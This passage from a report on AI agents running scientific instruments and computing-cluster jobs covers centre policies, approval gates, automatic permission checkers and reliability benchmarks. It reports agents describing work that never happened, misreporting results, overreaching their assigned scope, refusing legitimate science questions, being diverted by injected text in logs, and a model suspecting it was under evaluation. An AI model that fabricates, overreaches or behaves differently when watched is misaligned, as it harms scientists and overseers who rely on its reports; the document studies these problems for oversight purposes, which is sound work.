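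The longest of these beamline trials took place at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, near New York. Luthra and colleagues used a team of agents built on Claude Code to map films of nanoparticles in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours. The agents used Bluesky and other established scientific software to take and analyse the measurements. One scientist directed them and could at any time stop the separate program that connected them to the beamline. Setup took about two hours. Previously, a basic autonomous experiment took roughly six hours to set up and usually needed three experts.

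The agents made mistakes that the scientist had to catch. In the third session, the scientist asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 mm. The setting was correct, but the code didn't apply it. An agent that controls an instrument should therefore check what the instrument did as well as its settings.

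A model may also describe work that never happened. At the APS, Tripathi and colleagues found that the institution's connection to the model could silently drop a tool call. The model would then report a finished comparison of two calibrations and give sizes for files that did not exist. The team's software now withholds an answer if the model tried to call a tool and no tool ran.

Other trials are smaller. In the *EAA* demonstrations, an agent focused an X-ray microscope after trying eight positions. It also found a star-shaped test pattern in eight images, though a person could have read the pattern's exact position from the seventh. Vriza and colleagues gave several models three tasks at 26-ID, with four attempts at each. Only OpenAI's o3, now an old model, could reliably compare two kinds of image to choose a particle.

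These trials show that agents can run real experiments and save preparation time, but they are far too short to show how often an agent would damage something. Even if no damaging command occurred in the 50 hours at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17 hours, by the same 5% standard as for AEGIS's false alarms. A facility would need thousands of hours of records to establish that damaging commands are rare.

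### Tests of safety judgement

Benchmarks can test whether models recognize hazards that nobody would create on purpose. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou et al., 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. None of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Text questions also leave out much of the difficulty, because a person has already noticed the relevant objects and written them down.

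*LABSHIELD* (2026) uses images as well, and tests whether a model can recognise a hazard and plan around it. Laboratory hazards are often hard to see, as with transparent glassware, so a model that knows the rule about open flasks may still fail to notice one.

*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) draws on runs from a simulator and several models of ZEISS microscope. As its title indicates, benchmarks can help a laboratory decide whether an agent is ready for a known task, but a good score doesn't guarantee success on an unfamiliar one. Even an agent with excellent judgement therefore needs the limits in code.

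### What a robotic laboratory makes

Agents can also direct robots that make things. Zhu and colleagues describe how Coscientist, a system built on language models, planned chemical reactions and used a commercial laboratory's robots to carry them out. In another project, laboratories in five cities made and tested more than 1,000 candidate materials for organic lasers in a single AI-managed campaign.

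Before a robot starts work, the facility has to screen what the robot will make, in addition to setting limits on the equipment. A robot can mix permitted liquids at a permitted temperature and still produce a poison. In chemistry, screening means looking for toxic, explosive and legally controlled substances, including by-products. In biology, it means looking for dangerous organisms and toxins, and for genetic sequences associated with them.

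The facility should examine the actual recipe or sequence, because an agent's description of it may be mistaken or deliberately misleading. It also has to review related jobs together, since a harmless-looking order may be one stage of a harmful process. If several laboratories share the work, each may see only part of the process unless they exchange records. Software can compare a request with known hazards, but a new compound may not resemble any of them, so a qualified person needs to review doubtful cases.

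LAP covers only part of this. It can pass on a warning that a new compound reacts with air, so that the next instrument doesn't measure it in the open. But it assigns safety classes to operations, so a robot's mixing operation has the same class whatever it produces.

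## Who must approve an agent's actions, and who answers for them?

Under LAP, a responsible person would have to sign an approval before an agent could run a hazardous operation on an instrument. Computing centres have to decide whether a person must approve ordinary commands, such as submitting a job or deleting a folder, and an agent may issue hundreds of these in a day. The centres agree that the user is responsible when a command goes wrong, but they disagree about how many commands a person should approve.

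### Four centres' rules

The University of Arizona is the strictest of the four centres compared here. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans any workflow in which an agent keeps acting towards a goal without a human approving each action. An agent that edits a program, runs it and tries again on its own therefore breaks the rules, however small the program. Staff may end a session that looks unsupervised before they know what the user intended. The university's *Agentic AI* still allows agents to run commands that the user has reviewed and approved.

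The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) tells users not to run agents in automatic modes on its shared systems. Its *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* explains that a person who sees each command can stop a recursive delete or a runaway loop of job submissions before it starts. NCAR also offers a file of instructions for agents, including an instruction to show the user every job script and wait. Arizona would not count such a file as human oversight, because it doesn't accept safeguards that exist only in an agent's instructions.

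NERSC permits "user-directed" use of agents and recommends the workspace-write setting. This lets the agent edit files and run routine commands inside one folder without asking, but it needs permission to change anything outside that folder. It can still read every file that the user can. Users who want no permission prompts can run the agent in a container with no network connection and read-only access to shared data. Without a network connection, the model has to run inside the container too, unless the harness stays outside it.

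Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* requires confirmation only for destructive or hard-to-undo actions, such as deleting files or changing permissions on shared folders. It lets users have the agent make repeated attempts at research tasks such as drafting an analysis, where mistakes usually do little harm.

| Centre | Unattended operation | Actions that need approval | Limits on data | Who is responsible |
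|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Banned | Every command and job | No passwords or keys in prompts, and no unsupervised sending of protected data | The user |
| NCAR | No automatic modes on shared systems | Every shell command and job script | No agents in folders with credentials, or with restricted or embargoed data | The user |
| NERSC | Allowed within a sandbox | Changes outside the working folder | No prohibited data or credentials, and care with unpublished data | The user |
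| Purdue | No general ban | Destructive or hard-to-undo actions | No credentials, and regulated data only on approved systems | The user |

Arizona and NCAR rely on a person approving each command, while NERSC and Purdue leave users more freedom to decide how closely to supervise. Even where scientists must approve every action, as at Arizona, they remain fully accountable for what the agent does.

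Other centres also control which tools and data an agent may use. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, requires its own approval for outside MCP servers. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, asks staff to request a review before using AI with protected or restricted data. One reason for such limits is that an AI provider may keep the data it receives. *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide from Aalto Scientific Computing at a Finnish university, gives retention periods of up to five years for Claude and 30 days for OpenAI.

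### A job script that passes review

An approval gate is a point at which the harness stops and waits for someone to allow or refuse an action. Suppose an agent asks to submit this script, adapted from an example in NERSC's guide:

```
#SBATCH --account=projectA
#SBATCH --time=00:10:00
#SBATCH --nodes=1
#SBATCH --gpus=4
srun -n 4 python clean.py --input samples.h5 --out table.csv
```

A careful scientist can check which project the job will be charged to and that it can use at most one node for ten minutes. The last line starts four copies of clean.py, which is correct if the program divides the samples among its copies. If it doesn't, each copy processes every sample and adds the results to the same table, so every sample appears four times. The script looks the same either way, and the job can finish without an error in both cases.

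The mistake could then affect the science. For n samples with standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s / √n. An analysis that treats the 4n rows as separate samples gives approximately

s / √(4n) = ½ × s / √n

The average is unchanged, but it appears twice as precise as it is, so a chance difference could be mistaken for a real effect. To prevent this, the scientist would have to open clean.py, which the approval request doesn't show.

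*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, found the same limitation. Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effects. For example, an ordinary command to build a program can also run a malicious script that reads the user's SSH key.

Their alternative is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. With YoloFS, the scientist could inspect the finished table before accepting it, but would still have to notice the duplicates. YoloFS also can't recover used computing time or undo the leak of a secret.

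### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were harmful. The important figure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk. The fall during a session suggests fatigue, but it may also reflect that people who click quickly see more prompts.

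People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They saw few requests, each with its consequences described in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

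Yan also asked some participants to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The share of overreach that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The result still suggests that a centre can't rely on users to write their own restrictions.

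Knowing about the risks may not help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, and 43% among the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but a survey can't show what caused it. One explanation comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which attributes repeated approvals partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver, which knowing about the risks doesn't relieve.

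Some people supervise an agent by interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work while they are watching, but not during an unattended overnight run.

Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a way to reduce fatigue. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. On a cluster, a scientist could approve one plan with a fixed budget, and the agent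 would ask again before departing from the plan.

### Automatic approval

Several coding agents now use a second language model to approve actions. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that new interactive sessions now start in it on every plan. A scientist who opens Claude Code on an NCAR login node with the standard settings could therefore break NCAR's rules. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off if users run a copy the centre manages.

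Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read tool outputs, which might contain injected instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. A fast first check allows most actions, and a slower one checks the rest again.

This checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review would have added less than one percentage point. An automatic checker seems much better than a tired person at stopping obviously dangerous commands.

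Auto mode's checker does worse when a command is dangerous only because the user didn't ask for it. For example, it is meant to stop an agent that is asked to cancel "my job" and picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of them. Anthropic warns that auto mode can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

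Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three permission checkers on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were vague. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that were outside the permitted scope.

The main reason was missing information, as 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and project or component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

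| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, none of the three agents attempted an action outside it. So a scientist might gain more from writing "cancel only my test jobs in project A" than from approving each cancellation. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a scientist's own description may leave something out.

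A clear rule is also not enough if the checker can't tell what a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. In a comparison across nine models, checkers with clear rules still approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. When they could also read earlier tool outputs, which showed details such as each job's owner, the share fell to 4%. But reading those outputs exposes the checker to the injected text that Anthropic's design keeps out. Slurm could avoid the trade-off by giving the checker the job's owner and project directly, without its log or other free text.

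### PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes PegasusAI Studio, a web-based workspace where agents build and run scientific workflows. The workspace makes each user accountable for an agent but requires approval for only some of the agent's actions. It uses Pegasus, which turns an analysis into a network of connected jobs, and HTCondor, a scheduler that distributes jobs across many machines.

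When a scientist logs in through their institution, Studio starts a separate container for them and creates an HTCondor token in their name. Every program in the container, including the agent, runs under the scientist's identity, so HTCondor records the agent's jobs as the scientist's.

By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the scientist's workflow and data folders without asking. It needs approval to write elsewhere, partly because it might otherwise change its own permission settings. It also needs approval to submit a workflow, even if the scientist has turned off prompts for routine commands. The design includes a fully automatic level, but Thareja and colleagues want evidence of reliability before they move any kind of action to it.

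Studio always records each person's use of the agent, including the model, the number of tokens and the duration of tool calls. It keeps the text of prompts, responses and tool arguments only if the user agrees. This protects unpublished ideas, but if the user declines, an investigator may have a complete history of the jobs without the request that led to them.

Thareja and colleagues report four main case studies:

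| Analysis | Problem along the way | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term weather forecasts from radar | Three separate configuration faults | All 86 jobs succeeded |
| Gravitational waves from merging black holes | A web form sent a list in a format the program couldn't read | All 350 jobs succeeded in 54 minutes |
| Brain responses to faces in 24 people | A container failed on some of the machines | All 127 jobs succeeded in under six minutes |
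| Images of the black hole in the galaxy M87 | Two runs failed because three software containers were missing | All 55 jobs succeeded in under nine minutes |

In the M87 case, the agent read the failure records, rebuilt the containers with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. The successful run finished less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two requests. In the gravitational-wave analysis, a single approval of the whole workflow covered 350 jobs. Approving jobs together reduces fatigue, but a careless approval has much larger consequences.

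The evidence is observational. Thareja and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and most users so far have been Studio's developers or collaborators who already knew Pegasus. They say the cases show that the parts work as designed, but not how much effort Studio saves. They also didn't test whether its approval gates stop harmful actions.

### Who should answer for the damage

Holding the user responsible is simple because centres already do so for everything else that happens under an account, and they don't have to find out whether the person or the agent typed a command. The user also chooses the agent, its settings and the task. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for an agent's actions as if they had typed the commands themselves, and LUMI tells users that they are always responsible for their agents.

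This seems fair when a scientist turns off every safeguard and leaves the agent unattended, but less fair when the scientist follows the rules and could not have foreseen that a poisoned log, as in Li's example, would divert the agent to another project's files.

The fault may also be in the centre's own software. For example, its MCP server might lose the confirmation of a job and submit the job again, overwriting the results of the first run. The user cannot inspect the server in advance or repair it. Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* describes the centre's MCP servers and settings as prototypes, but its acceptable use rules make no exception for faults in them.

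Developers also control much of what goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that harness failures contributed to 218 of their 290 reports and model errors to 168, and many involved both. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where people may be more likely to blame the software than themselves. Still, a user can't fix a filter that blocks one delete command but allows another with the same effect.

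These cases support giving some duties to centres and developers. A centre could test its own tool servers, announce known faults and restore computing time lost to those faults. A developer could make prompts show a command's effects and warn centres before changing a default. Users would remain responsible for the task they set, the safeguards they turn off and the risks they could reasonably have noticed.

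The main objection is that a small centre might find it too great a burden to answer for every faulty tool and ban agents altogether, while developers can't test their products on every cluster. Some centres have nevertheless accepted part of the work. USC CARC supplies agents with its own safety layer, and Utah reviews outside MCP servers before researchers may use them. Neither measure makes the centre legally liable, but each is a precaution managed by people who know the cluster.

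The four centres' rules also deal mainly with access and conduct. For example, Arizona can restrict the account of someone who repeatedly breaks them. They don't cover who compensates a colleague for lost files or replaces a project's wasted allocation.

Government rules about data apply whether a person or an agent handles it. European data protection law covers personal data that an agent sends to a model provider, and export controls still apply to restricted research. The US Department of Energy recommends, but does not require, that agents have their own limited identities where possible instead of using a person's full account. At NERSC, one of the department's computing centres, agents still have the same permissions as the user.

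## How is an agent's reliability with these tools measured?

Before a centre lets an agent submit jobs without approval, it needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong. Published success rates are hard to compare because they measure different things, such as whether the agent finds the right tool, calls it correctly or finishes the whole task. A scientist who depends on the agent needs it to finish every time. In the phylogenetic run, for example, the agent found the tool for running functions and got its calls to work, but its summary covered only six of the ten species.

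### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that they all succeed is pⁿ. With 50 steps at 99% each,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the agent fails about four tasks in ten, although it rarely makes a mistake at any one step. Repeating a task has the same effect. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten has a chance of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of completing it five times running. If it runs every night for 30 nights, its chance of never failing is about 4%.

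Agents can recover from some errors, which improves these odds. Let d be the share of errors that the agent notices and r the share of those that it repairs. The probability that a step ends well then rises from p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − dr)

If the agent notices every error and repairs 80% of them, the success rate of each step rises from 99% to 99.8%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it notices only half of its errors and repairs 80% of those, the task succeeds about 74% of the time. A wrong file path usually produces an error message, but a species missing from a table doesn't. Recovery therefore helps most with failures that would have stopped the work anyway, and least with wrong results that look finished.

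### What Pan and colleagues measured and what they observed

Pan and colleagues systematically tested only one part of their system, Rhea's search for bioinformatics tools. They had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write 380 queries based on Galaxy's training tutorials. For example, gffcompare is the correct answer to a query for a tool that compares the accuracy of programs that assemble RNA transcripts. They scored the search by Recall@k, the share of queries for which the correct tool is among the first k results.

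Search worked worst when Rhea had only the tools' names, and improved as the group added descriptions, longer documentation and README files. This suggests that people who publish scientific tools can make them easier for agents to find by documenting them well. But each query has only one correct answer, so the test may count a suitable alternative as a miss. Scientists may also word their requests differently from a model that has just read the tutorial. A high score means only that the agent sees the right tool, and the agent still has to choose it and use it properly.

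Pan and colleagues made their other observations during case studies, without systematic trials. When a function failed on a remote machine, an agent read the Python error, worked out that its call was malformed and corrected it. Agents also repeated mistakes within a session, left parts of tasks undone and drew different plots for similar requests. The group doesn't report how many attempts it made, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these observations. The paper also reports two final energies for a copper structure, −130.71 eV in the text and −131.229 eV in the agent's summary in the appendix, perhaps because the numbers come from different runs.

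### Benchmarks with MCP tools

Other researchers have since tested agents on much larger numbers of MCP tools. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that human experts wrote for real servers. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks automatically and requires agents to succeed three times. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates personal applications such as email and social media.

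| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 tasks, 36 servers, 20 models | The answer earns at least 75% of the points for required facts | 82.2% (Meta's Muse Spark) |
| DynamicMCPBench | 750 tasks, 121 servers, 24 models | Three attempts all produce the required effects | 51.2% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| *MCP-Persona* | Tasks within one application and across several | The agent reaches the checkpoints for the task | Below 50% |

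MCP-Atlas and DynamicMCPBench did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents probably do better than the table suggests.

Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 GPT-5 completed 44.16% of the tasks in MCP-Universe, an earlier benchmark, according to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026). An early results table in Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* lists GPT-4o at 7.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.3%. But Opus 4.5 scores about 70% in the later MCP-Atlas paper, so some of the rise comes from changes to the test.

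In MCP-Atlas, the agent gets between 6 and 37 tools and needs between 2 and 8 of them, but the request never names them. A language model compares the final answer with a list of facts and awards one point for each correct fact and half a point for each partly correct one. Suppose the phylogenetic summary had to cover ten species, at one point each. A summary that covered six would score 60% and fail, but one that covered eight would score 80% and pass. An agent can therefore pass despite omissions that would matter to a scientist.

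Bandi and colleagues also used automatic diagnosis to find the main cause of about 6,900 failures:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Used no tool at all | 10.5% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Made a malformed call | 6.9% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Made another error of reading or reasoning | 17.5% |

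Nearly two-thirds of the failures therefore had little to do with calling tools. The pattern changes as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures and combined results wrongly in 8.7%, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 3.8% and 25.0%. A newer agent is more likely to do all the work and then misreport it, which is harder for a scientist to notice than an unfinished job.

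DynamicMCPBench checks what an agent did rather than what it wrote. First, an exploring agent pursues a goal on live servers. If it succeeds, a language model turns the record of its calls into a list of required effects, such as a call with certain arguments or a particular value in a result. Each agent being tested then works with recorded responses from the servers, and ordinary code checks for the effects. A task can also list forbidden effects, such as writing to the wrong target, and the agent fails if it causes one.

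Agents succeeded less often on tasks that needed more tools in sequence. The average success rate across all 24 models was 39% for tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. In the main test, the agent receives the tools it needs mixed with some it doesn't need. When Kamiński and colleagues changed the test so that the agent had to find them in a catalogue of 1,168 tools, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 percentage points.

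These scores are probably too low, because the code can reject a valid solution that the exploring agent didn't use. Human reviewers agreed with 74% of the code's verdicts on one model, and with about 95% of the passing verdicts. The bigger limitation for a research centre is that only 12% of the tasks change anything on a server, so the test has few equivalents of the actions that matter most to a centre, such as submitting jobs and moving files.

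### Tests on real clusters

Liu and colleagues used their ASCEND system on a real cluster in four cases, all with Claude Code. In one, they planted a fault in a program that ran on two graphics processors. The job failed after almost three minutes. The agent found the cause in the log, changed one line and resubmitted the job. The second run started 29 seconds after the failure and ran to completion.

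In another case, the agent reproduced the published accuracy curves of a weather model from its released forecasts, to within about 2.4% on average. The original paper didn't fully explain its smoothing method, so the agent tried three and kept the one that matched the published curves best. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent used the same curves to choose the method and to check the result.

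The agent also adapted a 12,693-line program that simulates landslides and similar flows so that it could use several processor cores, which cut a run from about twelve hours to about two. Liu and colleagues required the output to match the original program's exactly. Small differences led the agent to two bugs in the original, one of which erased parts of the advancing flow. Finding and repairing these bugs is the fourth case.

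Liu and colleagues call the cases "demonstrations of capability, not measurements of reliability". They supervised the agent throughout and didn't keep transcripts, so nobody can check which decisions were the agent's. To measure reliability, they wrote 16 tasks, 12 of them with planted faults, and planned to compare ASCEND with an ordinary coding agent and a fixed script. Each would get three attempts and 25 minutes per task.

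The full comparison has not been run because it needs an isolated cluster. On a shared one, an agent without enforced limits could harm other users. Only a small part has been run, in which the agents wrote job submissions without executing them. ASCEND and the ordinary agent each succeeded 10 times out of 10, and the script succeeded once out of 5. The agents' results are encouraging, but ten attempts are too few to pin down the true success rate. Liu and colleagues calculate that it could be as low as 72%, and at that rate an agent would succeed five times in a row only 19% of the time.

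In *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) used agents based on Google's Gemini to package well-known supercomputing programs, run them on rented cloud machines and tune them. The agents could choose among 21 types of machine, and human experts approved how performance grew with the number of machines. Ordinary code decided whether each step had succeeded, mostly from exit codes and status reports, and limited the number of retries.

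An exit code can show that a program ran, but not that the agent read the right number from its output. If the agent extracted the wrong number from a log, it would optimise the wrong thing and no error message would appear. Sochat and Milroy therefore ask a person to confirm the extraction rule before the agent relies on it.

### Repeated and reworded requests

The arithmetic at the start assumed that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. On DynamicMCPBench, the strongest models succeeded on a single attempt 7 to 8 percentage points more often than on three in a row, which puts the best model's single-attempt rate at about 59%. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, the model would succeed three times in a row only about 20% of the time. It managed 51% because it could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

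In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in more detail. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

If c of n answers are correct, the probability that k answers drawn from them are all correct is

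C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times out of six. A single answer is right 83% of the time, but four answers are all right only 5/15, or 33%, of the time. Kelly and colleagues multiply this figure across the four variants to get the chance that all 16 answers in a group are correct. The last column of the table gives the chance that 16 fully independent answers would all be correct, for comparison.

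| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | If all 16 were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Astra is less than seven points ahead of Opus 5.5 on single answers but 29 points ahead when every answer must be right. A centre that compared only their single-answer scores would miss most of this difference.

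Every model does better than it would if its errors were independent, because they cluster on particular questions. But they cluster much less within groups of similar questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the four variants in each group were independent, it would get all four right in 77.4% of groups, close to the actual 80.5%. In one group, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant, while there were few mistakes on the other three. Repeating one test request many times can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be when scientists word the request in their own ways.

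The error rates don't apply directly to agents on a cluster. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Such misreadings would matter for an agent that reads plots or microscope pictures, but less for one that reads logs. Human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

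### Long research tasks at OpenAI

The best recent evidence on long tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents in their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's figure for March was 23%.

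Agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Checking a training run resembles watching a long job on a cluster, so a centre might reasonably trust an agent to monitor jobs long before trusting one to rewrite the scheduling software.

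OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may pick ones that suit an agent. They also know the agents well and work on systems built for them. A biologist who uses a cluster twice a year might get worse results from the same model. But success on these tasks doubled in seven months, so a centre shouldn't base a lasting policy on a figure from October.

### Why test scores can mislead

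Most of these tests are run under more controlled conditions than those on a shared cluster. DynamicMCPBench uses recorded responses so that the servers behave the same for every model. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated the recorded calls on the live servers, only 33% of the effects were identical. Nearly all the other calls still worked but returned something different. Search services for scholarly and government sources were among the least stable, with 19% to 25% identical. An agent that does well on a recorded database may therefore behave differently a month later, and its score won't reflect this.

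The grader can be wrong too. Bandi and colleagues had three language models grade every MCP-Atlas answer, and each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the grader, which is enough to change the order of the leading models. Kelly and colleagues also used a model as the grader, and a second model flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly acceptable.

Graders written as ordinary code can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues' first grader gave ASCEND 10 out of 10 and the ordinary agent 6 out of 10. It handled ASCEND's structured job descriptions better than the other agent's shell scripts, and wrongly failed four of the scripts. If they hadn't checked the grader, they would have reported a 40-percentage-point advantage that didn't exist.

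Refusals also make reliability harder to measure, especially in biology and chemistry, where safety filters sometimes block legitimate questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when another model answered the ones it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A microbiology group would want to know both scores.

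These benchmarks also contain few hostile inputs. DynamicMCPBench includes destructive tools that resemble the right ones, but this tests whether an agent confuses tools rather than whether it resists an attack. Security benchmarks cover attacks separately, and TaskBound, the one designed for clusters, has not been published. No published test measures how often an agent finishes ordinary cluster work while someone tries to divert it.

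Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This suspicion matters more for tests of whether an agent stays within its task than for tests of whether it can write a job script. An agent that stays within its task during a test may not do so in real use, but it has little reason to write worse job scripts there.

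A cluster built only for testing makes this worse, since an agent can easily notice that the cluster has no other users and no real data. But letting an agent run without limits on the real cluster puts other people's work at risk. A centre can reduce the problem by testing the agent in isolation first, then comparing the results with supervised use on the real system.

### What a facility should measure

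Testing an agent on a centre's own tools and tasks is a better guide to its reliability there than a public ranking. The DynamicMCPBench software can generate tasks from any set of MCP servers, and it requires a sandbox for servers that change data. A centre could add requests from its own users, with planted faults like those in Liu and colleagues' suite. It should test with the model, harness and settings that scientists will use, and word each request in several ways.

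For each run, an evaluation should record separately whether the agent found the right tool, called it correctly and finished the task. It should also count forbidden effects, refusals and errors the agent didn't notice. The main score should be the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt and with every wording of the task. Staff should keep full transcripts, because otherwise they can't tell whether a person helped or why a run failed.

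The grader also needs testing. Liu and colleagues made ten deliberately broken versions of a scientific program to check whether their grader would reject them. At first it caught only six, partly because of faults in the test. A centre can check its own grader with results that have missing samples, duplicate rows or the wrong units.

By the same 5% standard as for AEGIS's false alarms, a centre needs an agent to complete about 59 varied tasks, not one task 59 times, without failure to have good evidence that its success rate is above 95%. If the agent fails some tasks, the centre needs to test it on more.

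The evidence should match the access that the centre is about to grant:

| Next level of access | What the agent should show first |
|---|---|
| Read status pages and documentation | It finds the right tool in the centre's full catalogue and reports values correctly |
| Submit small jobs to a test queue | It writes correct job scripts for varied requests, causes no forbidden effects and stops at the retry limit |
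| Submit ordinary jobs under an approved plan | It completes long tasks in every attempt, or reports clearly what it left undone |
| Run unattended | It does as well in supervised use on the real cluster as in the tests, including when staff plant misleading text in files |

The required success rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. An agent that fails one job in five but always reports the failure may be acceptable for small test jobs, because the scientist loses only a little computing time. An agent that returns a wrong result in 2% of runs without reporting a problem could do more damage, since nobody would know which results to check. A centre should repeat the tests whenever the model, the harness or an important tool changes. Developers sometimes change the model behind a service without any action by the centre. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, became unavailable before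 Kelly and colleagues could evaluate it, and Google redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

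## When can a scientific result produced by an agent be believed?

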